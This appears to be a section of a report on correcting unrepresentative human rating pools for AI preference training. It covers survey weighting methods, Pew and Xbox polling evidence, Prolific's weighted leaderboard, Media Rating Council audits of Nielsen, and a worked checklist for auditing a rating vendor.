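Paying raters by the task rewards skimming. Paying by time removes that reward, though it can encourage raters to work slowly or leave the task open while they do something else. It also won't fix a bad design. Kern and colleagues paid a fixed hourly wage, and the layout still changed the labels. Slow work isn't necessarily careful. In Beck's experiment, time spent was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, although slower participants did somewhat better once the researchers adjusted for age and other traits.

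Eckman and colleagues recommend that developers try the task on a few people before collecting data, keep definitions on the screen, write at or below a tenth-grade reading level, and ask one thing at a time. Raters can't give a good answer to "Which reply is more helpful and honest?" when one reply is more helpful and the other is more honest.

A pretest can also show that raters interpret a question differently, which repeating questions won't reveal. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each can answer consistently under their own interpretation. A developer could discover this in an afternoon by asking ten people to explain their choices aloud, and could then replace "helpful" with a separate question about each quality.

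## Weighting the ratings, and what weights cannot repair

Weighting counts some respondents more than others so that a sample matches known population totals. A developer whose rating pool has too few older people, for example, can count their ratings more heavily. Pollsters do this routinely, and it requires no new raters.

Suppose 100 people compare two replies. Eighty belong to group A, and 70 percent of them prefer the first reply. The other 20 belong to group B, and 40 percent of them prefer it. The recorded result is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40, or 64 percent. If the target population is half A and half B, the developer gives each rater

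weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the pool

Each A rater then counts as 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625 of a person, and each B rater as 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5 people. The weighted result is 55 percent, and the difference in reward scores falls from 0.58 to 0.20.

The new figure depends heavily on 20 people, so it is less precise. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the loss:

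effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 100² / (80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 64

Weighting reduces the effective sample size from 100 raters to 64, and the margin of error grows from about nine points to about 12. The developer loses this precision whether or not the weights do any good. If the two groups had stood at 70 and 67 percent, weighting would have moved the result by less than a point for the same loss of precision. One compromise is to cap the weights so that no B rater counts as more than two people, which gives a result of 58 percent and an effective sample size of 80.

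### Three ways to weight a pool

Real pools are usually unbalanced on several traits, and there may be no population total for every combination of them. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) describes the usual solutions. The most common is raking, which needs only the population totals for each trait separately. It corrects one trait at a time, then repeats the cycle because each correction disturbs the previous one.

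Suppose the pool in the example has 60 men and 20 women in group A, and 10 men and 10 women in group B. The target is for half the pool to be in group A and for half to be men.

| Step | Weight, A men | Weight, A women | Weight, B men | Weight, B women | Share in group A | Share who are men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 70% |
| Correct the groups | 0.63 | 0.63 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 50% | 62.5% |
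| Correct the sexes | 0.50 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 46.7% | 50% |
| Correct the groups again | 0.54 | 0.89 | 1.88 | 3.13 | 50% | 50.9% |

After a few more rounds, both totals match their targets. By then a woman in group B counts about six times as much as a man in group A, and the effective sample size has dropped from 64 to about 60.

Propensity weighting instead estimates how likely each kind of person is to be in the pool. The developer combines the pool's records with a file of people representing the target population, then trains a model to predict which file each person came from. Each rater's weight is the probability of coming from the population file divided by the probability of coming from the pool. If the population file contains 50 people from each group, a member of group B has a 50/70 chance of coming from that file and a 20/70 chance of coming from the pool, so the weight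 is 2.5 again. The method is useful when there are many traits, because the model can pick up combinations that raking would miss. But it needs individual records for the target population, and it can produce some very large weights.

Multilevel regression with poststratification, or MRP, models the answers themselves. The developer divides the population into cells, such as women over 65 with a degree, and fits a regression that estimates the result in each one. If a cell has only two raters and both chose the first reply, a simple average would put it at 100 percent. The regression pulls that figure towards the results for cells that share some of the same traits. The developer then averages the cells according to their size in the population:

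estimate = sum of (people in the cell × estimated result in the cell) / total population

With two well-filled cells, as in the example, this gives roughly the same 55 percent.

### When the people in the pool differ from their own group

All three methods require that, within each weighting cell, the people in the pool resemble those outside it on the thing measured. In terms of Meng's identity, taking part must be uncorrelated with the answer within a cell.

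Suppose the members of group B who signed up are unusual, and only 20 percent of those outside the pool prefer the first reply. The true figure for the population is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20, or 45 percent, but the weighted result is still 55. Most people prefer the second reply, and the reward model learns to favour the first. The error that remains is

remaining bias = sum over cells of [cell's population share × (result in the pool − result in the whole cell)]

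which is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 20, or 10 points. Weighting has removed nine of the original 19 points of error, and nothing in the ratings shows that the other 10 are there.

Weighting can also make a result worse. If 60 percent of group B outside the pool preferred the first reply, the true figure would be 65 percent. The unweighted 64 would be almost right, and weighting would lower it to 55.

A pool can therefore have the right demographic profile and still give bad estimates. For *Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys*, Kennedy, Mercer and colleagues (2016) gave the same questionnaire to nine opt-in samples and to the Pew Research Center's own panel. Before weighting, the two least accurate samples were among the closest to the population in their demographics. Across the opt-in samples, estimates differed from government benchmarks by an average of 11 points for Black Americans and 15 for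 Hispanic Americans. Kennedy and colleagues write that matching the Hispanic share of the population does little good if the Hispanics surveyed differ from other Hispanics.

Weighting also assumes that the answers are accurate, as *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out. Bogus respondents often claim to belong to scarce groups, which get the large weights. If five of the 20 B raters were impostors, together they would carry an eighth of the total weight.

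### How much error weighting removed in Pew's tests

Across the nine opt-in samples in the 2016 study, the average error after weighting ranged from 5.8 to 10.1 points. Pew's probability panel had the fifth-lowest average error of the ten samples, and an opt-in sample that Pew called "sample I" had the lowest.

The vendor of sample I adjusted it for ideology, political interest and internet use as well as the usual demographics. Two of the benchmarks, voter registration and internet use, were among the adjustment variables, which gave the sample an advantage, but it still came first when those benchmarks were excluded. It also came first when Pew replaced the vendor's weights with its own standard ones, so better selection of respondents must have helped too. Pew's own panel had an average error of 13.4 points on civic and political engagement but only 4.1 on everything else, the lowest of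 any sample. Pew had recruited its members at the end of a 20-minute telephone survey about politics, which probably put off people with little interest in public life.

In the 2018 study, Mercer and colleagues tested whether better weighting could have closed such gaps. They bought more than 30,000 opt-in interviews from three vendors and drew samples of 2,000 to 8,000 from them. They weighted each sample in several ways, using either demographics alone or demographics plus party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical Christianity. They also tried matching, which keeps the respondent most similar to each person in a representative file and discards the rest. Before weighting, the average error on 24 benchmarks was 8.4 points.

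| Method | Demographics, 2,000 people | Demographics, 8,000 people | Demographics and politics, 2,000 people | Demographics and politics, 8,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raking | 7.7 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Propensity weighting | 7.7 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Matching | 7.9 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 |

Even the best weighting removed only about 30 percent of the error. Adding the political variables helped far more than any change of method, mostly on questions related to those variables. On political engagement, demographic weights reduced the average error of 22.3 points by 2.9, while weights that also used the political variables reduced it by 11.7. On personal finances, adding the political variables made the estimates slightly worse.

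With raking on the fuller set of variables, quadrupling the sample cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5 but left the average bias at 6.3.

Five years later, Pew compared three opt-in samples with three probability panels on 28 benchmarks. It used about 5,000 people from each and weighted all six the same way. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 5.8 points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the probability panels. For adults under 30 and for Hispanic adults, the opt-in samples were off by about 11 points and the probability panels by 3.6. By then, partly in response to the 2016 results, Pew was recruiting its own panel by post and also weighting it on volunteering.

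Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* found that errors varied widely across benchmarks. The weighted opt-in samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points and understated the share who had worked in the past week by 12. Yet all six samples were close on how people had voted in 2020, and the opt-in samples were more accurate on turnout, which the panels overstated by eight or nine points. Some of the opt-in error came from bogus respondents who said yes to everything, and weights could not have corrected it because it did not come from an unbalanced sample.

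Pew runs a probability panel, so it has some interest in the result. Survey firms with other products disagree about what to conclude. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that buyers should stop treating random selection as a guarantee of accuracy. They work for Verasight, which sells both probability and opt-in samples. The 2016 results and the turnout figures from 2023 support them to some extent. But this evidence shows only that probability samples have faults too, so it offers little reassurance to a developer weighting a pool of volunteers.

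### The Xbox election poll

Weighting can work even when the sample is very unrepresentative. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, by Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, used a daily poll on Microsoft's Xbox games console during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. The poll collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93 percent of the sample but 47 percent of the electorate, and people under 30 made up 65 percent of the sample but 19 percent of the electorate. Mitt Romney lost the election, but the unweighted answers pointed to a landslide in his favor.

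The researchers used MRP, dividing voters into 176,256 cells, one for each combination of sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. One regression estimated how likely people in each cell were to support either main candidate, and another estimated how many of those supporters chose Barack Obama. The researchers then averaged the estimates, weighting each cell by its share of the 101,638 voters in a 2008 exit poll. On the day before the election, their estimate of Obama's share was off by 0.6 points. The average error across the states and Washington, DC was 2.5 points. Their estimate for women aged 65 and over was within a point of the 2012 exit poll's figure, although older women are not the Xbox's main market.

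Raking did less well on the same data. Gelman, Goel and colleagues report in *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data* that it produced plausible figures but seemed to overstate Obama's support throughout. They also stress how much the estimates depended on the party and past-vote questions. Someone who voted for Obama in 2008 was very likely to do so again, so owning a games console mattered much less once the model accounted for past vote. The within-cell condition was therefore probably close to true.

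This is strong evidence that a badly skewed sample can give good estimates, but few rating projects have the same advantages. The researchers had a question that strongly predicted the answer they wanted to estimate, a large exit poll that recorded the same trait, and hundreds of thousands of respondents to fill the cells. They also studied only one election and published their estimates after it, although they used only population data available before the vote.

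Polls had shown large swings after the first presidential debate. Using the Xbox data, Gelman, Goel and colleagues found in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that the mix of people answering had changed more than voters' intentions had. A drop in ratings the week after a product update may likewise reflect a change in who rated. Weighting each week's raters to the same totals would remove the part of the drop that comes from changes in the mix of traits the developer has recorded.

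### Copying labels from scarce raters

Machine-learning software often takes a plain list of labelled examples, so *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) turns survey weights into extra copies of the data. The method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), calculates each rater's weight in the usual way, multiplies all the weights by a constant, and rounds them to whole numbers. In the example, multiplying 0.625 and 2.5 by 1.6 gives 1 and 4, so the developer keeps one copy of each A rater's choice and makes three extra copies of each B rater's. The dataset now has 160 rows, 80 from each group, and 55 percent favour the first reply. Its effective sample size is still 64.

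The researchers tested PAIR in a simulation with 3,000 tweets from the hate-speech experiment by Kern and colleagues. They imagined a population split equally between lenient people, who were less likely than average to find a tweet offensive, and strict people, who were more likely to. Each group differed from the average by 5 to 30 percentage points. A representative dataset had six labels per tweet from each group. Two skewed datasets had three labels per tweet from strict people and either six or nine from lenient people. To make the adjusted dataset, the researchers copied the three strict labels in the six-to-three version.

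They then trained small text classifiers on 2,000 of the tweets and tested them on 500 others. Classifiers trained on the skewed data gave probabilities further from the share of people who had called a tweet offensive, and this gap widened as the two kinds of people differed more. Training on the adjusted data reduced the gap to about what it was with the representative data. PAIR did not help overall with hate speech, which was rarer, but it seemed to help on tweets the original raters had disagreed about.

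The classifiers hardly differed on a standard accuracy score, which measures whether each tweet ended up in the right category. This is a concern for anyone who judges a reward model by how often it picks the winning reply. RLHF also uses the size of the majority, and a model can get that wrong while picking the better-liked reply in nearly every pair.

The simulation can't show that weighting works on real raters. Its simulated raters differed only in whether they were strict or lenient, and the researchers knew which was which, so the within-cell condition held by design. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it is hard to know which traits affect the labels or to find population figures for those traits.

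### Prolific's weighted leaderboard

The largest public attempt to weight real judgments of chatbots is HUMAINE, a leaderboard run by Prolific. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the method. Prolific recruited 23,404 of its members in the United States and Britain, in 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Each member chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models. After at least three exchanges, they picked a winner or declared a tie, overall and on each of four qualities.

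The analysis is a form of MRP built on the Bradley-Terry formula. Each of the 28 models has an overall score and an adjustment for each age group, ethnic group and political affiliation. The researchers average those adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population, and add the result to the overall score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best of the 28.

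Age made the most difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Many models in the lower half had nearly equal scores, so some of these differences in rank are probably due to chance. But chance alone would not obviously produce larger differences for age than for ethnicity and politics. A leaderboard with mostly young voters could easily get the order wrong for everyone else.

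HUMAINE's weights are more careful than any made public for the pools used in training, but they cover only age, ethnicity and politics. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that education, sex and income are missing and leave them for future work. More seriously, every participant belongs to Prolific. A 60-year-old who tests chatbots online for £9 an hour may be more at ease with them than most people of that age, and giving such people more weight doesn't add the views of those who aren't on Prolific. The weighted ranking describes older adults in general only if that difference doesn't affect which model they prefer.

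Even a project of this size runs short of data in some cells. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used a version of the HUMAINE data with 15 models, in which the largest ethnic group supplied 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, so the smallest group averaged about 13 votes per pair.

### Why preference data resist weighting

A preference dataset for training usually has far fewer than 13 votes per comparison. Most InstructGPT comparisons had one judgment, and if it came from group A, there was no group B judgment on that pair to weight more heavily. Weights can then work only through the reward model, which has to learn group B's preferences from their judgments on other prompts. If the B raters avoided medical questions, those judgments may be a poor guide to which medical answers they would choose.

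In a small pool, weighting also magnifies personal quirks. Suppose two of 40 contractors are over 55, but 30 percent of the target population is. Each of the two gets a weight of 6 and accounts for 15 percent of the total weight, so one person's fondness for bullet points counts as the taste of half the people over 55. By Kish's formula, the effective sample size falls from 40 to about 17. If the pool has nobody over 55, weighting cannot add that group, and any MRP estimate for it would be a guess based on younger people.

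Developers also lack population totals for the traits that predict ratings. Weighting by party and past vote worked for the Xbox poll because they predict votes, and the 2018 Pew study found that the choice of variables mattered more than the weighting method. The equivalent traits for chatbot ratings might be a taste for detail, a tolerance for flattery, or trust in AI, and no census measures these. Demographic traits are easy to count but do little to predict how a particular person will rate, so weights based on them may leave most of the differences between a pool and the population uncorrected.

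A developer whose target population is its own users has better data for weighting, because it can record how often they use the product, in what language and for what kinds of task. If heavy users prefer terse replies and make up 60 percent of the raters but 15 percent of all users, the developer can use exact totals to correct for their overrepresentation. For a wider public, it could ask a probability panel a few questions about chatbots and use the answers to estimate the totals, much as Pew takes its figures for party and religion from other surveys. Either approach would probably help more than a more elaborate weighting method.

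An error that remains after weighting also matters more in a reward model than in a poll. A pollster who publishes 55 percent instead of 45 has one wrong number. A reward model carries the error over to prompts that no rater saw, as the classifiers trained on skewed labels did with new tweets in the PAIR simulation, and training on that model's rewards then magnifies the error. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, the unweighted 64 percent would multiply the odds of the first reply by about 315. Weighting the ratings to 55 percent would reduce that factor to about seven, but the true 45 percent would have divided the odds by about seven.

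The closest equivalent to MRP for training would be a reward model that takes the rater's traits as an input. The developer could use it to predict how each group would judge a new reply, then average the predictions by population share. The offensiveness study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues gives some reason to try this, since describing the raters improved predictions for whole populations. The model would also help with the shortage of raters per item, because it could estimate group B's view of a pair that only group A had judged. But that estimate would still be based on the members of group B who joined the pool, so in the example it would put the group at 40 percent instead of 20.

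## Auditing a pool and reporting how it was built

A buyer can learn little about a rating pool from the finished ratings. The vendor or the developer holds the records of who declined, who failed the test and how much work each person did. Advertisers have the same problem with television ratings, because they can't inspect the homes that Nielsen measures. So the American media industry relies on an outside auditor, the Media Rating Council (MRC).

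### How the Media Rating Council works

In 1963 and 1964, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held hearings on the accuracy of broadcast ratings. It decided that independent audits run by the industry would work better than government regulation. The industry set up the Broadcast Rating Council, which later became the MRC, and the first standards took effect in March 1964.

*Written Testimony of George W. Ivie* (Ivie, 2009) describes to Congress how the council, which Ivie runs, audits a ratings company. The company volunteers for the audit and pays for it. At least once a year, an accounting firm checks how the company recruits its sample, collects and edits the data, and calculates the ratings, and it also checks any outside contractors. Its report can be 400 pages long. A committee of council members studies the report and recommends whether to grant, deny, suspend or withdraw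 accreditation, and the full board then votes.

In 2009 the council had about 115 members, including broadcasters, publishers, advertisers and advertising agencies. Ratings companies can't join. Broadcasters earn more when ratings are high and advertisers pay less when ratings are low, so the members have reason to look for errors in both directions. Most AI rating pools don't have customers with opposing interests. The same developer often commissions the ratings, trains on them and reports the results, while the people who use the chatbot never see the records.

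The audit reports are confidential, and the council can announce only its decision unless the ratings company and the accountants agree to release more. In return, the company must tell all its customers about its methods and performance, including its response rates and how its sample compares with the population. A similar arrangement might suit AI companies that regard their preference data as a competitive advantage, since an auditor could inspect the data without publishing them.

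### What the standards would require of a rating pool

Many of the rules in the Media Rating Council's *Minimum Standards For Media Rating Research* (2011) would need little change to work for AI:

| Rule for a ratings company | Possible equivalent for a rating pool |
|---|---|
| Define the target population and describe any part that the sampling list leaves out | Say whom the ratings should represent and who cannot join |
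| Report how many people the company selected and how many gave usable data | Report how many people the vendor invited, tested, removed and kept |
| Keep records of refusals and rejected diaries, with reasons, for at least 11 months | Keep the invitation list and the ratings of people who quit or failed |
| Report standard errors and, where appropriate, effective sample sizes | Allow for many comparisons coming from the same rater |
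| State and quantify all weighting, and justify it with evidence | Give results with and without weights |
| Keep broadcasters' employees and their households out of the sample | Keep AI companies' employees and their households out of the pool |
| Tell customers about a change of method in advance and estimate its effect | Have raters judge the same replies under the old and new methods |
| Disclose special promotions that may have inflated ratings | Disclose any appeal to a model's fans to vote for it |

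Advance notice of changes would be especially useful, because a new screen layout can change the ratings even when the chatbot stays the same.

The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) interprets these rules for AI systems. It applies the rule about target populations to training data as well, so a company should disclose any sampling biases in that data. It also suggests that customers ask what a model's developers treated as the truth and how they vetted the training data. The guidance doesn't cover chatbots, but a buyer of preference data could ask the same questions.

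The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for pollsters in the United States, expects researchers who publish a result to disclose who paid for it, which population it describes, how they recruited respondents, what they asked, and how they weighted the answers.

OpenAI's account of the InstructGPT pool would meet much of that standard, although its demographic figures came from fewer than half the contractors. Anthropic's 2022 paper also reported the share of the work done by the busiest raters, a figure pollsters rarely need to report. Prolific has explained how it weights its leaderboard. Each account leaves gaps, but together they show that developers and vendors can disclose most of what a pollster would without identifying individual raters.

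### The television audience that Nielsen undercounted

After the COVID-19 pandemic began, Nielsen stopped sending technicians into the roughly 40,000 homes in its national television panel, so faulty meters went unrepaired. Next TV's *VAB Asks MRC To Suspend Nielsen Ratings Accreditation* reports that some homes stayed in the ratings after the residents had moved out. A meter in an empty house records no viewing, which looks the same in the data as a family choosing not to watch.

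Networks began complaining in the summer of 2020 that the falling ratings couldn't be right, but Nielsen's chief executive, David Kenny, insisted that they were reliable. In May 2021 the MRC published an analysis of February's ratings. Nielsen had found 9,400 homes that it would normally have excluded until it dealt with their problems. Removing them showed that total television use among people aged 18 to 49 had been 2 to 6 percent higher than reported, and that the number of people using television had been 1 to 5 percent higher.

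According to TV Tech's *MRC*, 93 percent of the major networks' ratings for commercials in this age group changed by no more than 0.02 points. One rating point is 1 percent of everyone in the group, and many programmes reach less than that, so even a change this small can be a noticeable share of a programme's audience. For a programme with a rating of 0.5, 0.02 points is 4 percent of its audience.

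Nielsen and the networks both had a lot of money at stake. Tully (2022), in *A maverick CEO is fighting to keep TV's Nielsen ratings on top*, reported that the Video Advertising Bureau, the networks' trade group, estimated the networks' lost advertising revenue at $1.6 billion to $2.3 billion. Nielsen took in about $3.5 billion a year, and its ratings set the price of 95 percent of American broadcast and cable airtime. Kenny, Nielsen's CEO, admitted to mistakes but said the networks were also trying to hide how many viewers they had lost to streaming.

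The networks' estimate may be too high. The bureau had called the MRC's figures an "adjustment factor" for the pandemic, and the MRC publicly corrected it, according to MediaPost's *MRC* (2022). The figures covered only February 2021, which the MRC had chosen because it thought the problem was worst then, so applying them to the whole year would exaggerate the loss.

Nielsen asked for a pause in its accreditation in August 2021, but the MRC's board voted to suspend it. TV Tech's *MRC Suspends Accreditation of Nielsen’s National Television Service* reported that the suspension would take effect in mid-September and also cover Nielsen's ratings for local markets. The local panels had left out homes that received television only over broadband, which Nielsen acknowledged had caused "a gap and bias in measurement".

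Tully reported that, as of February 2022, no major television client had withdrawn significant business from Nielsen after it lost accreditation. Nielsen regained accreditation for its national ratings in 2023. An audit has limited force when customers have no alternative. At a U.S. Senate hearing in the mid-2000s, the sponsor of a bill to make Nielsen accept the council's changes called the company "the only game in town", but accreditation remained voluntary.

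A ratings company can also withdraw its ratings from auditing. VideoAmp, one of Nielsen's rivals, did so in July 2026 but will reconsider in 2027, according to Daily Research News' *VideoAmp Withdrawn from Accreditation, MRC Confirms* (2026).

The timing would be a bigger problem for AI. Nearly a year passed between the networks' first complaints and the published finding. Under a typical six-week contract for preference data, the developer might train and release a model before an auditor found anything wrong. It would make more sense for auditors to review a vendor's standing procedures every year and for the developer to run quick checks on each delivery. One audit of a large vendor could also serve all the developers who buy from it.

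### A warning about guessed demographics

Nielsen's current national service, Big Data + Panel, combines its recruited households with data from set-top boxes and smart televisions in about 45 million homes. The MRC accredited it in January 2025. Within months, the council noticed some strange results, which it described in the Media Rating Council's *MRC Releases Update on the MRC-Accredited Nielsen National Big Data + Panel* (2026). In the first half of 2025, total impressions among people aged 25 to 54 averaged more than 10 percent below the same period of 2024. (An impression is one person's exposure to a programme or advertisement.)

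A set-top box can record which channel is on but not who is watching, so Nielsen uses a machine-learning model to estimate who lives in each home. Suppose the model mistakes 10 percent of viewers aged 25 to 54 for older people and makes no errors in the other direction. The measured audience in that age group would fall by 10 percent even if nobody stopped watching. The council did not say how much of the fall in Nielsen's measurements came from such errors, and some of it may reflect a real drop in viewing.

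In September 2025 the MRC told Nielsen that keeping its accreditation depended on progress in four areas:

- an independent source for population estimates of household viewing technology;
- more accurate modelling of viewers' demographics;
- simpler weighting with smaller standard errors;
- better representation in the panel of groups such as Hispanic and mainly Spanish-speaking households.

The Video Advertising Bureau had also criticised the demographic model. It compared ratings from the combined service with ratings from the panel alone for 33 networks over four weeks. The two sets of ratings differed by more than 20 percent in 45 to 58 percent of the hours, depending on the age group, Marketing Dive reported. Nielsen, which had earlier said that the model was not causing significant differences, called the analysis "seriously flawed and manipulated" and said the bureau had mishandled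 sports broadcasts in different time zones. The MRC's demands support the broadcasters' view that the model needed work, but they don't confirm the bureau's figures.

Nielsen adopted a new source of population estimates in February 2026 and made progress on Hispanic representation. It planned to change the modelling and weighting in April, but postponed this to 31 August because customers asked for more time to study the effects. The Media Rating Council called the requests reasonable and left the accreditation unchanged (*MRC Releases Nielsen National Big Data + Panel May 2026 Status Update*, 2026). Customers would therefore keep using the old model for almost a year after the council's warning. They had contracts that depended on the ratings, so even a correction could be disruptive.

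*Nielsen sets August 31 for seven changes to US TV ratings currency* (Rijo, 2026) describes the August package. One change was meant to stop the demographic model from making households look older than they were. Another updated the new population estimates, which came from a 2024 survey and were already out of date. Nielsen would also make more use of wrist-worn devices that pick up a programme's sound, so that panel members don't have to log in when they watch.

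Developers could run into both problems if they weight thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A developer that guesses users' ages from their conversations will build errors in those guesses into its weights. Population totals for chatbot users may also go out of date quickly, because people are still taking up the technology. A small panel of users whose ages the developer knows would help reveal both kinds of error. Differences between the audience panel and the combined data were among the signs that alerted the MRC.

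In its most recent action, in October 2026, the council revoked accreditation for Nielsen's portable-meter radio ratings in Baltimore, Jacksonville, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh and denied it in 18 other markets (Jacobson, 2026, *MRC Yanks PPM Accreditation From Four Markets*). Nielsen also uses the portable meter to estimate how many people watch television together (MediaPost, 2026, *MRC Revokes, Denies Nearly Two Dozen Nielsen PPM Markets*). The radio decision doesn't show that the television estimates are wrong, but it gives television customers a reason to ask whether they are.

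### A worked checklist for judging a pool

A developer can ask a vendor for its records without waiting for an industry auditor. In an invented example, a vendor offers 12,000 comparisons between detailed and short replies, made by 200 raters. The raters chose the detailed reply 58 percent of the time, and the developer wants to know whether its American users would too.

| Check | What the developer finds | What it means |
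|---|---|---|
| Target population | The vendor recruited "English-speaking adults" | Some raters may never have used the product |
| Recruitment | Raters need a degree, but 55 percent of users don't have one | If the two groups differ by 10 points, the error is 5.5 points |
| Drop-out | The vendor invited 5,000 people; 600 started, 250 passed the test and 200 remained after screening | The ratings come from 4 percent of those invited |
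| Raters per item | One rater judged each of 11,000 pairs, and five judged each of the other 200 | Only the 200 pairs show how much raters disagree |
| Work per rater | Twenty people made half the comparisons | The effective sample size is about 1,300 |
| Screens | The result was 55 percent before the vendor removed 50 raters | The choice of screen moved the result by three points |
| Repeat agreement | Raters gave the same answer to 82 percent of repeated pairs | About 20 percent of choices may be random |
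| Weights | Weighting by age and frequency of use lowers the result to 56 percent | The pool was unbalanced on at least one of these traits |
| Small probability sample | On a shared set of pairs, a random sample of users chose the detailed reply 47 percent of the time, and the weighted pool 56 percent | The pool probably favours detail more than users do |

The effective sample size depends on how evenly the raters share the work:

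effective sample size = 1 / [correlation × sum of squared workload shares + (1 − correlation) / number of comparisons]

A rater's workload share is their fraction of all comparisons. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05, as in the earlier example of 30 raters, the 12,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 1,300 independent ones, which gives a margin of error of 2.7 points. If all 200 people had done the same number of comparisons, the total would have been equivalent to about 3,000 independent ones.

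Suppose the 50 raters the vendor screened out had supplied 2,000 comparisons. To bring the overall result down to 55 percent, they must have chosen the detailed reply only 37 percent of the time, while people clicking at random would have chosen it about half the time. The vendor may have removed people who sincerely preferred short replies, or people who chose them to save reading. The developer can check how these raters did on pairs in which one reply was plainly broken. If they usually rejected the broken reply, they were probably paying attention, and the vendor should put them back.

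Random choices don't explain the preference for detail. If a fifth of the choices are random, the careful ones favour the detailed reply 60 percent of the time, so correcting for the random ones makes the preference slightly stronger.

For the last check, the developer picks 1,000 people at random from its list of American users. Four hundred of them agree to judge ten pairs each, drawn from a set of 50 that the vendor's raters also judge. At $20 a person, this costs $8,000, less than 2 percent of a typical $500,000 contract. The nine-point gap between the two samples has a margin of error of about four points, assuming the same correlation and allowing for the weights.

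The 600 users who did not respond could still change the result. For all 1,000 users to match the pool's 56 percent, those 600 would have to choose the detailed reply 62 percent of the time, 15 points above the rate among users who responded. That is possible, so the developer should follow up with some of them before deciding that the pool's figure is wrong.

This comparison is the most useful check because it can reveal the combined effect of recruitment, drop-out, screening and weighting, even if the vendor's records are poor. It can't show which one caused the gap, and it applies only to the quality that the raters judged. The developer shouldn't use this pool to decide how long replies should be, but its raters might still judge reliably whether a reply follows instructions. Another 50 shared pairs would help to test that.
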